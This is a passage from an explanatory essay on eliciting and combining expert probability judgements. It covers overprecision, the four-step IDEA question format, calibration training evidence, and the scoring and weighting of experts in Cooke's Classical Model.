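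Fischhoff and his colleagues attributed this to availability, meaning that people don't think of causes that the list leaves out. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen argued in 2005 that people also start by spreading probability evenly over the options they see, and then adjust too little. The person's answer is then *w*/*n* + (1 − *w*)*q*, where *n* is the number of options, *q* is the probability the person would otherwise give, and *w* is the weight of the even split. An engineer with *q* = 30% for internal erosion and *w* = 0.4 would say 38% if the choice is "erosion or something else", and 28% if the elicitor lists four causes. Fox and Clemen found the effect even when the options were ranges of a stock index, where people can see every possibility, so availability can't be the whole explanation. An elicitor can detect the effect by dividing the options differently for different experts.

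### Overprecision

Moore and Healy, in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, report that when people give ranges they are supposedly 90% sure of, the ranges contain the true value less than 50% of the time. The dam experts in the first section did no better, since at least seven of their eleven ranges missed. If errors follow a bell curve, a range that contains the truth half the time extends 0.67 standard deviations either side of the best guess, but a 90% range has to extend 1.64. Someone whose ranges contain the truth half the time would therefore have to make them about 2.4 times as wide to reach 90%.

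Random error in the width of a person's ranges can look like this bias. Someone's 90% ranges might have the right width on average, with half of them 50% too narrow and half 50% too wide. On the same bell curve, the narrow ranges contain the truth 59% of the time and the wide ones 99%, which averages 79%. The wide ranges can't make up for the narrow ones because they can gain at most 10 percentage points. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman separated the two effects in experiments published in 2004. They found that uneven widths contribute to overprecision, but that the main cause is ranges that are too narrow on average.

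A later paper by Soll, Palley and colleagues, *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, offers a reason for the narrowness. It distinguishes uncertainty about which outcome will occur, as with a coin toss, from uncertainty due to a person's own lack of knowledge. A dam engineer faces both, because some dams fail faster than others and the engineer doesn't know exactly how the failure times are spread. People's distributions roughly match the real variation in outcomes but don't widen enough to cover their own ignorance, although they are aware of it.

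Experts tend to centre their ranges closer to the truth than novices do, but they also make them narrower, so their ranges contain the truth about as often as novices' ranges do.

### The four-step question format

The IDEA protocol uses a format that addresses anchoring and overprecision together. For a dam, the elicitor would ask these questions in this order:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible number of days the dam would last?
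2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible number of days?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest values?

The words "realistically" and "plausible" discourage experts from giving useless limits such as zero and a million. A confidence below 50% would mean that the expert thinks the truth is more likely to be outside the range than inside it, which Hemming and colleagues say experts rarely believe. When experts are estimating the probability of a single event, the researchers drop the fourth question, because it would ask experts how confident they are in a degree of belief.

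The expert gives the lowest and highest values before the best guess, to avoid anchoring on it. An engineer who has just written "60 days" may set the bounds by moving a little below and above 60. Starting with the lowest value makes the engineer think about how the dam could fail quickly, and the highest value then requires thinking about what could hold it together for months.

Another reason to ask about confidence last, instead of asking for a 90% range from the start, is that people are better at judging how likely a given range is to contain the truth than at producing a range for a set probability. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes an experiment by Karl Teigen and Magne Jørgensen in which people gave 90% ranges for quantities such as the population of Spain, then estimated that the ranges would contain the truth far less often, for example 50% of the time. Anders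 Winman, Patrik Hansson and Peter Juslin found in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) that overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged the probability that a given range contained the quantity.

### Rescaling the ranges

Experts who choose their own confidence levels give ranges that an elicitor can't compare directly. Hemming and colleagues rescale them all to a common level. If *L*, *B* and *U* are the lowest value, the best guess and the highest value, *C* is the expert's confidence and *S* is the common level, then

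new lower bound = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*

new upper bound = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*

Suppose an engineer's best guess is 60 days, with 60% confidence that the true value is between 40 and 100. To convert this to a 90% range, the elicitor multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, or 1.5. The lower distance grows from 20 to 30 days and the upper one from 40 to 60, so the new range is 30 to 120 days.

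This is linear extrapolation, which assumes that confidence rises in proportion to distance from the best guess. Every extra ten percentage points of confidence extends the range by 3⅓ days below and 6⅔ days above. At 100% confidence the range would be about 27 to 127 days, as if nothing beyond were possible. A bell curve's tails thin out, so each extra ten points widens the range by more than the last. Fitting half a bell curve to each side of the same answer would give a 90% range of about 21 to 138 days. Linear extrapolation to a higher confidence level therefore gives a narrower range than a bell curve does.

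The formula can produce impossible bounds. If the target were a percentage, the analyst would cut off an upper bound of 120 at 100. If the expert's best guess is also the lowest value, the formula never moves the lower bound, whatever confidence level the elicitor wants. The formula also assumes that the expert's stated confidence is accurate. If an engineer's 60% ranges contain the truth only 45% of the time, stretching them does not correct the overconfidence.

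Hemming and colleagues use the rescaled ranges mainly so that experts can compare their answers before discussing them, and ask anyone whose rescaled range looks wrong to change it in the second round. Relying on rescaling only to this extent seems right. In *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, the psychologist Jonathan Baron describes overprecision as a psychological problem. He expects no mathematical fix to work consistently, but thinks some psychological manipulations might help a lot.

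### Evidence that the format matters

Soll and Klayman asked for 80% ranges in two ways. They either asked for both ends at once or asked separately for a value that the truth had a 10% chance of falling below and a value that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. The two methods should give the same range, but the separate questions reduced overprecision. Their explanation is that people asked two questions search their memory twice and find more varied evidence. In one such comparison, reported in an essay co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern, the truth fell inside 39% of the ranges that people gave in one go and 57% of those they built from two questions.

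The essay takes this gap as evidence that the case for human overconfidence is overstated. If the same people can look much less overconfident after a change of wording, some of the narrowness of their ranges must come from how they produce them and not from what they believe. That is a fair point about human nature, but the ranges are still too narrow for an elicitor who needs to use them, since even 57% is well short of 80%.

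The four-step format did better with experts. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) reports two studies with epidemiologists and public health experts (21 and 24 people) and one with 34 ecologists and biologists. Across the three, the experts' 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time, an overconfidence of 11.9 percentage points (confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3). Speirs‐Bridge and his colleagues call this a substantial improvement on earlier studies, but those studies used different people and questions.

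Their comparison of the four-step format with a three-point one is a better test. In the three-point format, the elicitor sets the confidence level and the expert gives only the bounds and a best guess. The four-step format had an advantage of *d* = 0.61, where *d* measures an effect in standard deviations and 0.5 counts as medium. The confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true advantage could be anything from negligible to very large.

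*Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments on whether the order of questions affects the accuracy of people's estimates. Members of the public estimated percentages, such as how many of an adult's bones are in the head, or how many survey respondents had petted a cat in the last three days. Some gave their best guess before giving lowest and highest values and a confidence level, and others gave it afterwards. The researchers analysed answers from only 550 of the 1,312 people they recruited. They excluded the rest mainly for failing attention checks or giving incoherent answers, such as a lowest value above the highest.

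Putting the bounds first did not make the ranges wider or better calibrated. After rescaling to 80% confidence, the ranges contained the truth only 62% to 67% of the time. Best guesses improved slightly. Each experiment used three kinds of question, giving nine comparisons in all. Only one was statistically significant, so Mandel and colleagues urged scepticism. But in all nine, errors were smaller when the bounds came first, by an average of 1.7 percentage points on errors of about 21. The pooled effect was *d* = 0.285 (confidence interval 0.117 to 0.453). The benefit looks real but small, and it takes no extra work if the elicitor needs the bounds anyway.

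Earlier experiments on the order of the questions gave conflicting results. Richard Block and David Harper's *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991) found that writing down a best guess first improved calibration, the opposite of what anchoring predicts. Soll and Klayman found that the order made no difference to how often the ranges contained the truth. The effect could still be larger among experts, who may have more to recall when they think about extremes. But on present evidence, the confidence question is a better reason to use the four-step format than the order of its questions.

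A more radical change is to stop asking for bounds. In his dissertation, Haran divides the entire scale of possible values into intervals and asks people to give each one a probability, with the total fixed at 100%. He reports that this reduces overprecision and sometimes eliminates it. Partition dependence may be part of the reason, because somebody who starts from an even split over ten intervals begins with a very wide distribution, which offsets the tendency to give ranges that are too narrow. If so, the elicitor's choice of intervals would also influence the answer.

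### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Some experts avoid these biases without any special format. In 2009, Kahneman, who studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied the quick and often excellent decisions of fire commanders, tried to work out when each of them was right. They agreed on two conditions for trusting a skilled person's intuition: there must be stable links between what the expert can observe and what happens next, and the expert must have learned those links through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They did not include the expert's own certainty, because people can feel just as sure of a hunch when neither condition is met.

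A weather forecaster who predicts tomorrow's rain can learn from experience, because pressure, humidity and cloud are linked to rain in much the same way each year and the outcome is known within a day. Suppose the forecaster announces a 90% chance of rain on 50 days a year, but it rains on only 35 of them. That leaves 15 dry days instead of the expected 5, which is hard to miss. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, list meteorologists, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players as well-known exceptions to poor calibration, and all of them get timely feedback. However, feedback does not guarantee good forecasts. The Weather Channel's forecasts overstated the chance of rain despite daily chances to learn.

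A political pundit who predicts where a country will be in ten years meets neither condition. Revolutions and wars are rare, and they differ so much that the signs of one may not help predict the next. If the pundit makes one such forecast a year, the first result comes after ten years, and a thirty-year career yields about twenty results. Tetlock followed 284 professional commentators and advisers for a study he published in 2005. Roughly 15% of the events they considered impossible happened, and about a quarter of the events they considered certain did not.

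Whether the conditions hold depends on the task, not the job title. The same forecaster has had no such practice at predicting rainfall in 2050, while the same pundit may be good at predicting next week's vote in a parliament that has voted hundreds of times. The superforecasters answered questions about Syria that covered months, not decades, and soon learned the results.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century New York physician who felt patients' tongues and predicted which of them would develop typhoid. He was usually right, because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was spreading the disease. Dam engineers have a milder version of this problem. When they judge that a leak is dangerous, the owner lowers the reservoir, so they never learn how long the dam would have lasted. An engineer can therefore become very good at spotting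 leaks over forty years of inspections but learn nothing about how long a leaking dam will last.

### Calibration training

Training courses are meant to give people feedback that their jobs don't. Kelly and Mandel tested a three-to-four-hour commercial online course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. Analysts rarely learn promptly how their assessments turned out. In the course, they answered general knowledge questions, saw their scores and learned techniques such as the equivalent bet. A person who claims to be 80% sure of an answer imagines choosing between winning $1,000 if the answer is right and spinning a wheel that gives an 80% chance of winning $1,000. Somebody who prefers the wheel is less than 80% sure and should lower the figure. To estimate a range, trainees learned to start with an extremely wide one and then narrow it.

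Before and after the course, the analysts answered two types of question about city populations, 20 of each. In one type, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. In the other, they said whether a statement comparing two cities was true and how sure they were, from 50% to 100%. Bias is confidence minus the share of correct answers, and miscalibration is the absolute value of that difference.

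| Task | Bias before the course | Effect on bias | Effect on miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% ranges | Overconfident | Reduced, *d* = 1.17 | Improved, *d* = 1.05 |
| True or false | Underconfident | Increased, *d* = 0.37 | Slightly worse but not significant, *d* = 0.22 |

After the course, the analysts were less confident about both ranges and true-or-false statements. If they had learned to judge how much they knew, they should have become less confident about ranges but more confident about true-or-false statements. Their share of correct true-or-false answers fell from 80% to 76% while their underconfidence grew, so their average confidence must have dropped by more than four percentage points. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other (*r* = −0.10 for bias). Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered people's confidence. If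 so, it would make a well-calibrated person underconfident.

The study had no control group, so some of the change may come from taking the test twice. The range result also needs care, because anyone's ranges will contain the truth more often if they are made very wide, and hit rates don't show whether the ranges were still useful. Including two tasks was a major strength of the design, because the range result alone would have made the course look very successful.

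The analysts' underconfidence at the start is consistent with the hard–easy effect, which Stone and Opel (2000) describe in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*. People tend to be overconfident on questions they get right 50–70% of the time and underconfident on those they get right 80–100% of the time. The analysts began at 80%. Before prescribing a course that lowers confidence, an elicitor should therefore find out whether the experts tend to be overconfident or underconfident on the kind of question they will answer.

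Stone and Opel's own experiment compared two kinds of teaching. Some participants judged works of art and received feedback on how well their confidence matched their results, while others received lessons in art history. The feedback reduced overconfidence, improving the calibration score described in the first section, but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The lessons did help with that, improving the refinement score, but they also made people more overconfident. Feedback need not take long. In a study by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), people sat through 11 sessions of 200 questions each, and most of the improvement came right after the first session.

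*Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (Babadimas, Boras and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people can train on general knowledge questions and then apply the skill to their own field. The participants were 54 students and recent graduates of petroleum engineering in Adelaide. They first answered general knowledge questions, such as how many countries the Nile crosses, by giving ranges they were 80% sure contained the answer. Twenty-five then received a personal report on their overconfidence, with advice on widening their ranges, and the other 29 served as controls. Both groups then answered more general knowledge questions, followed by questions on petroleum engineering, such as how much stiffer a hard sandstone is than coal.

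The trained group's ranges contained the truth 42% of the time before the report and 59% afterwards, significantly more often than the controls' on the same questions. The difference was about *d* = 0.6, calculated from the published test. On the petroleum questions the trained group reached about 50%, almost the same as the controls. This shows no transfer compared with the controls, but about half of the gain transferred if it is measured from the group's own starting point of 42%. Babadimas and colleagues firmly conclude only that any transfer was well short of complete. They suggest that the students didn't recognise the petroleum questions as the same kind of problem.

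The control group was not ideal. The researchers moved two people who failed a quiz on the report from the trained group into the control group, and 72% of the controls had already taken a course that taught calibration, compared with 40% of the trained group. If that course had helped the controls with petroleum questions in particular, the comparison would understate the transfer.

*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* gives more encouraging results. Over 11 weeks, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football. Under half an hour of generic training modestly reduced their overconfidence and improved their Brier scores. The researchers, who describe the study as exploratory, compared students by matching those with similar characteristics, but the students may still have differed in ways that weren't measured. They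 also forecast probabilities of events instead of giving ranges, so the result doesn't show that the same training would widen a petroleum engineer's ranges.

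## Calibration and the use of test questions

Training courses try to improve people's ranges before the ranges are used. An elicitor can also take the ranges as they are and give more weight to the experts who do well on test questions, as in Cooke's Classical Model. This is called performance weighting, as opposed to equal weighting, which counts every expert the same.

### Scoring an expert on ten test questions

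The expert answers every test and target question with a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These three numbers divide the possible values into four bins. Suppose an engineer is asked how many days a dam lasted and answers 20, 40 and 80. The engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that the true figure is below 20, a 45% chance that it is between 20 and 40, a 45% chance that it is between 40 and 80, and a 5% chance that it is above 80. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert's bins should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.

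The elicitor looks up the true values and counts how many fell into each bin. A simple check would count only the misses, meaning true values outside the 90% range. Colson and Cooke calculate that a well-calibrated expert has a 7% chance of missing three or more out of ten, a 1% chance of missing four or more, and a 0.2% chance of missing five or more. The Classical Model uses all four bins, so it also detects experts whose medians are nearly always too high or too low. If *M* is the number of test questions, *sᵢ* the observed share in bin *i* and *pᵢ* the expected share, then

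*r* = 2*M* × [*s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)]

The part in brackets is the relative information of the observed shares with respect to the expected ones. It is zero when the two match and grows as they diverge. An empty bin adds nothing to it. If the expert's percentiles are right and the questions are independent, *r* roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's score is the p-value, the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get an *r* at least this large, so higher scores are better.

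The table works this out for two engineers who answer ten test questions each.

| | Below the 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above the 95th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected count | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Engineer A's count | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Contribution to A's *r* | 1.39 | −0.94 | −0.94 | 1.39 | 0.89 |
| Engineer B's count | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Contribution to B's *r* | 16.64 | −3.01 | −3.24 | 10.75 | 21.13 |

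Engineer A's p-value is about 0.83 and engineer B's is about 0.0001. B's ranges missed seven of the ten true values, which hardly ever happens to someone whose 90% ranges contain the true value 90% of the time. Hanea and Nane (2021) point out in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that A's score is the highest possible with ten questions, because a score of 1 would require some bins to contain half a true value. Reaching 1 takes at least twenty questions.

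Cooke calls this p-value the expert's statistical accuracy. He stopped calling it "calibration" because scientists and engineers kept taking that to mean adjusting the experts like instruments. Despite its name, statistical accuracy doesn't measure how close the expert's medians are to the truth.

Ten questions are enough to separate A from B, but not to make fine distinctions. Hanea and Nane describe two invented experts who give identical 90% ranges for ten questions and differ only in four of their medians. One scores 0.83. The other gets those four medians exactly right but scores only 0.39, because a true value equal to the median counts as below it, which makes the bin counts 1, 6, 2 and 1. Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above a threshold such as 0.05 as good and giving little weight to differences above it. The chi-square distribution is also a poor approximation with so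 few questions.

### From scores to weights

An expert can get a respectable accuracy score by giving very wide ranges. If those ranges catch all ten true values, with five above the expert's medians and five below, the expert still scores 0.55. The Classical Model therefore also includes an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the interval that covers every expert's percentiles and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. If *qᵢ* is the share of this interval that the expert's bin *i* takes up, the information score for that question is the sum of *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*) over the four bins. The expert's overall information score is the average over the questions. For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, the analyst measures the interval on a logarithmic scale.

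Suppose a panel's answers about one dam run from 10 to 110 days, so the extended interval is 0 to 120. An engineer who answers 20, 40 and 80 gets an information score of 0.43. One who answers 30, 40 and 60, a range half as wide, gets 1.01.

An expert's weight is proportional to accuracy times information. If engineer A's average information score is 0.43 and engineer B's is 1.01, the products are about 0.36 and 0.0001, and A gets more than 99.9% of the weight. B would need an information score of about 3,600 to match A's weight. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) reports that information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of less than three, so giving narrow ranges can't make up for poor accuracy.

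Experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst usually picks the cut-off at which the weighted combination scores best on the test questions, and this tends to leave only one or two experts. The cut-off is also needed to make the combined score a proper scoring rule, at least over a long run of questions. The analyst then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and uses them to average the experts' probability distributions.

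Colson and Cooke describe a study of how much invasive species carried by ships had harmed fishing and other benefits people get from the US Great Lakes. Before the official figures came out, nine experts answered 13 test questions, such as how many pounds of fish commercial boats landed in 2006. The table shows three of the experts and the two ways of combining all nine experts' answers. The information scores are for the target questions.

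| | Statistical accuracy | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 6 | 0.454 | 0.42 | 65% |
| Expert 2 | 0.097 | 1.01 | 35% |
| Expert 9 | 0.000000002 | 2.34 | 0 |
| All nine, equal weighting | 0.044 | 0.28 | |
| All nine, performance weighting | 0.928 | 0.42 | |

The other six experts all scored below 0.001 for accuracy. Expert 9 had the highest information score on the panel and the worst accuracy. The two combinations gave similar medians, but the 90% ranges from equal weighting were 34% wider on average. The accuracy of 0.928 is optimistic because it comes from the same test questions used to set the weights.

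Cooke argues against weighting experts by adding up their scores for single questions, such as Brier scores, although this would be simpler. Suppose an expert gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 coin tosses. Every toss earns the same score however it lands, so the total is the same for 100 heads as for 50, although 100 heads would be overwhelming evidence against the 50% forecast. Cooke also constructs a case in which a badly calibrated rain forecaster gets a better total than a perfectly calibrated one who uses the same probabilities equally often. The badly calibrated forecaster resembles the bold forecaster in the first section, and relabelling the forecasts would help. But a dozen test questions are too few for relabelling, so the elicitor has to use the experts' ranges more or less as given, which is a good reason to put calibration first.

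### Choosing test questions

The Classical Model depends on its test questions. Hanea and Nane rate each question by whether it concerns the same subject as the target and whether anyone knows the answer yet. The table applies their ratings to a panel estimating how long leaking embankment dams last.

| | Nobody knows the answer yet | The elicitor knows the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject | Most desirable: how fast a named embankment dam will be leaking in next month's monitoring report | Reasonably desirable: how long a dam survived, according to an unpublished accident report |
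| Neighbouring subject | Reasonably desirable: how fast a river levee will be leaking in next month's report | Last resort: how fast a levee eroded in an unpublished experiment |

Experts can't already know the answers to test questions about the near future. These questions also look like any others, so experts can't tell that they are being tested. The elicitor still has to make sure that the answers appear in time. In Hanea and Nane's example, a panel meets in November to estimate what share of European children will be unvaccinated in 2030. The test questions ask about 2015–2018, and the official report for those years comes out in December.

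General knowledge questions are a poor test of an expert. According to Colson and Cooke, experts do no better than other people on questions such as the population of Venice, and their scores don't predict how well they do in their own field. A question from the field can also be a poor test if it only requires memory. An engineer may simply remember the height of a dam, but answering the target question requires weighing several uncertain things at once.

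The form of the question also matters. In two studies cited by Hanea and Nane, experts who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. Weighting experts by a test of one skill would therefore have favored the wrong people for the other. The petroleum students in the previous section are another reason not to assume that skill transfers, because their training on general knowledge carried over only partly to their own subject.

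Even carefully chosen test questions can differ from the target questions in ways that matter. The Great Lakes panel's test questions were about fishing and water use in 2006. Its target questions included the same quantities in 2025, and what they would have been if the canal system that lets ocean ships into the lakes had never opened. An expert who estimates last season's catch well may still be poor at estimating what would have happened without the canals, and no one will ever be able to check those estimates against data.

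Cooke originally recommended eight to ten test questions, however many target questions there are. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 target questions, a figure based on practice, not studies. Finding good questions takes specialist knowledge, and the specialists who help write them can't join the panel. The background material must not contain the answers. In one study of ice sheets, the team spent more time agreeing on the best set of questions than thinking them up.

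### The argument for performance weighting

The case for performance weighting has three premises:

1. Experts on the same panel differ in how well their percentiles match the truth.
2. These differences last from one question to the next and are not just luck.
3. Experts who do well on the test questions also do well on the target questions.

If all three are true, a pooled answer should improve when the better scorers get more weight. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) provides the largest body of evidence, analysing 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. Cooke invented the method and co-authored most of the other analyses discussed here.

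Experts clearly differ in their scores. About three-quarters of the 530 experts had a statistical accuracy below 0.05. In 33 of these studies, the best expert's accuracy score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's (Colson and Cooke, 2017, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*). Such ratios exaggerate the differences between experts, because the p-value falls very fast as misses accumulate. Engineer A's score is more than 8,000 times engineer B's, though their results differ by only five misses.

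Luck can also make scores differ. The random expert hypothesis says that luck explains all the differences. Cooke and colleagues tested it by randomly reassigning the answers to each question among the experts on a panel, so that a scrambled expert might have one real expert's answer to question 1 and another's answer to question 2. If the differences were luck, scrambling wouldn't systematically change a panel's scores. If one expert is consistently better than another, scrambling mixes good answers with bad ones and lowers the high score. Scrambling the answers of engineers A and B could produce bin counts of 2, 3, 3, 2 and 3, 2, 3, 2, which score about 0.10 and 0.01. The pair's average accuracy would fall from 0.41 to 0.06.

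The researchers made 1,000 scrambled versions of each panel. If luck alone explained the differences between experts, the real panel's average accuracy should be higher than in 95% of its scrambled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. This happened in 20 studies, a result luck would produce less than once in a trillion attempts. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck alone may still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels, whose members may be equally good or equally bad.

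The scrambling test is strong evidence that differences between experts persist across test questions, but it doesn't show what causes them. Engineer B may know as much about dams as engineer A but habitually give ranges that are too narrow. That habit is still a reason to give B's ranges less weight, although calibration training might be a better remedy.

Equal weighting could be as good as performance weighting even if the random expert hypothesis is false, although Cooke and colleagues also argue otherwise. Experts may really differ while ten questions are too few to show by how much, and the resulting noisy weights could do worse than equal ones.

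The more direct evidence comes from testing the weights on questions that weren't used to set them. Cooke and colleagues set the weights using 80% of a study's test questions and compared the two kinds of weighting on the remaining 20%. They repeated this for every possible split, of which a study with ten questions has 45. Performance weighting had the higher combined score, accuracy times information, in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur about once in five million attempts.

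Performance weighting had the better combined score because its ranges were narrower. Its mean statistical accuracy on the hidden questions was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weighting, but both are satisfactory, since a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5. In the earlier set of 33 studies, its information score was about double that of equal weighting, which corresponds roughly to 90% ranges of half the width. For many decisions, narrower ranges are well worth a small loss of accuracy, but somebody deciding whether to evacuate a valley might prefer the wider ones. The Classical Model also aims to maximise the combined score, so comparing the methods by that score favours performance weighting.

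The advantage of performance weighting depended heavily on having a very good expert. Its combined score was typically 2.1 times that of equal weighting when the best expert's accuracy was above 0.5, but only 1.2 times when the best expert's accuracy was below 0.5. The weights could also be unstable. The ice-sheet study had 20 experts and 16 test questions, and the analysis computed weights from 560 different sets of 13 of those questions. Eight experts received weight from at least one set, and seven of them had weights ranging from zero to the entire weight, depending on the set. Cooke and colleagues accept that these results support performance weighting as a method, but not any particular set of weights.

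All the hidden questions were still test questions. There is hardly any direct evidence that test scores predict performance on target questions, because people consult experts when they can't observe the target. Colson and Cooke note that researchers later observed the target quantities in only two of the 45 studies conducted up to 2006. The 42 wins are therefore evidence about performance on a target question only to the extent that it resembles the test questions.

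### Critics of the Classical Model

Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued in 2015 that weighting experts unequally is unlikely to bring significant benefits, because it is hard to construct a reliable and valid measure of what an expert knows about the subject. The swings in the ice-sheet weights support their point about reliability. Hanea and Nane's two invented experts also support it, because the one with four perfect medians would get only about half the other's weight if their information scores were similar. The gap between test and target questions supports their point about validity.

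The best reply is that the weights, however crude, have performed better than equal weights in most studies. Hanea and Nane also argue that the Classical Model rests on requirements such as accountability, neutrality, fairness and empirical control, and say they know of no critic who has proposed a further requirement it violates. But a method can meet every requirement of fairness and still produce poor weights, so this doesn't answer Bolger and Rowe. Hanea and Nane themselves think equal weighting is probably the better choice when every expert on a panel scores very badly.

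Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether performance weighting still wins on questions that weren't used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke report that he removed one test question at a time, set the weights with the others, and predicted the answer to the removed question. Performance weighting won in 9 of 14 studies, which is not statistically significant, since a fair coin would give nine or more heads in 14 tosses about 21% of the time.

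Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. In their example, one expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. Ten tosses produce five heads and five tails, so the experts get equal weight and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes a toss that came up tails, the other nine contain more heads than tails, and the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight. The combined forecast then gives the removed toss only a 32% chance of tails. Removing a toss that came up heads likewise lowers the forecast for heads to 32%.

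The bias is real, but the coin example exaggerates it because the two experts are equally bad and a single toss can decide which one scores better. The bias would be smaller if one expert were clearly better. In the coin example, most of the bias also remains when the analyst hides two of the ten tosses, so Cooke's own comparison on hidden questions may understate the advantage of performance weighting. Clemen's sample was small and not random, so the later result of 42 wins in 49 is stronger evidence. Other analysts have had mixed results. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none in a later analysis of 40, and Colson and Cooke found that those calculations differed greatly from the standard software's.

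In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (2020), Hemming and colleagues added the Classical Model's weights to the IDEA protocol in a case study with ecologists. They found that the weights can improve the pooled judgements, but that nobody can count on this in advance. They see test questions as mainly useful for checking which combination best represents the uncertainty, which may be the equally weighted one. This seems to be the most useful advice for a single study, because the elicitor needs the test questions anyway to learn anything about the experts' calibration, and can then calculate both combinations with little extra work.

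Another criticism is that the score's bin counts don't distinguish a true value just outside a range from one that is far away. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) compared the chi-square score with four alternatives that use the exact position of the true value in the expert's distribution. It applied all five to 6,864 expert estimates from the same 49 studies.

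Using the exact position requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution between and beyond the three percentiles, and the results depended heavily on that assumption. Under the Anderson–Darling score, which puts extra weight on the tails, 46% of the experts scored above 0.05 when the researchers spread probability evenly within each bin, but only 17% did when they fitted a smooth curve. Under the chi-square score, which needs no such assumption, 27% scored above 0.05.

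Performance weighting has better statistical accuracy than equal weighting on four of the five scores, including the chi-square score. The exception was a version of the continuous ranked probability score, which fails to detect experts whose answers are consistently too high or too low and favors underconfident ones. The agreement among the other four is reassuring about the choice of score, but it is not independent support for performance weighting, because Rongen and colleagues, who include Cooke, tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them.

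### Pooling distributions or averaging percentiles

Both kinds of weighting average the experts' distributions. Many analysts average the percentiles instead because it is easier and seems equivalent, but it can give a very different result. Cooke and colleagues show this with two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the lower ends and the upper ends gives a 90% range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range but lies where neither expects the truth to be.

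To average the distributions, the analyst averages the probabilities that the two experts give each possible value. If each expert's median is in the middle of the range and the tails extend by the usual 10%, the pooled 90% range runs from about 0.05 to 10.95, with most of the probability in two clumps at the ends. The interval from 5 to 6 gets less than half a percent, whereas averaging the percentiles would have given it 90%. The pooled distribution still shows that the experts disagree, which is often the most important thing a decision-maker can learn from them.

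Averaging experts' percentiles gives a narrower result than pooling their distributions, which is partly why Kenneth Lichtendahl and colleagues recommended it in 2013. Pooling makes the result too wide if the experts are already well calibrated, but most experts in these studies are overprecise. When Colson and Cooke checked 33 studies, averaged percentiles had a statistical accuracy below 0.05 in 18 of them and below 0.001 in 9. Pooling the distributions with equal weights never scored below 0.04.

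The choice matters even to someone who wants only a single best estimate. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of the equally weighted and performance-weighted distributions were both close to 200. As with the Kuwaiti health claim in the first section, very high answers from a few experts distort the average much more than the pooled median.

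Across 570 such predictions, the error from averaging medians was typically 1.46 times the error from pooling distributions with equal weights and 1.65 times the error from pooling them with performance weights. Cooke and colleagues describe the second figure as a 65% reduction in error, but going from 1.65 to 1 is a 39% reduction. Dividing 1.65 by 1.46 shows that the error with equal weights was only about 13% larger than with performance weights. For best estimates, then, most of the gain came from asking for whole distributions and pooling them, which requires no test questions.

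### Status and performance

Experts' respect for one another may be a poor substitute for test questions, though it takes less work to use. For *Expert status and performance* (2011), Mark Burgman and colleagues asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on a set of questions. The experts largely agreed on who would do well. According to Colson and Cooke's summary, these rankings across six panels correlated with years of experience and publication record, but not with how well the experts actually did.

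Other shortcuts have worked no better. Aspinall and Cooke found in 2013 that experts' ratings of each other did not closely match their rankings on test questions. In 2008, Cooke and two colleagues tried weighting experts by how often other scientists cited them, and some of the resulting combinations had unacceptably low statistical accuracy.

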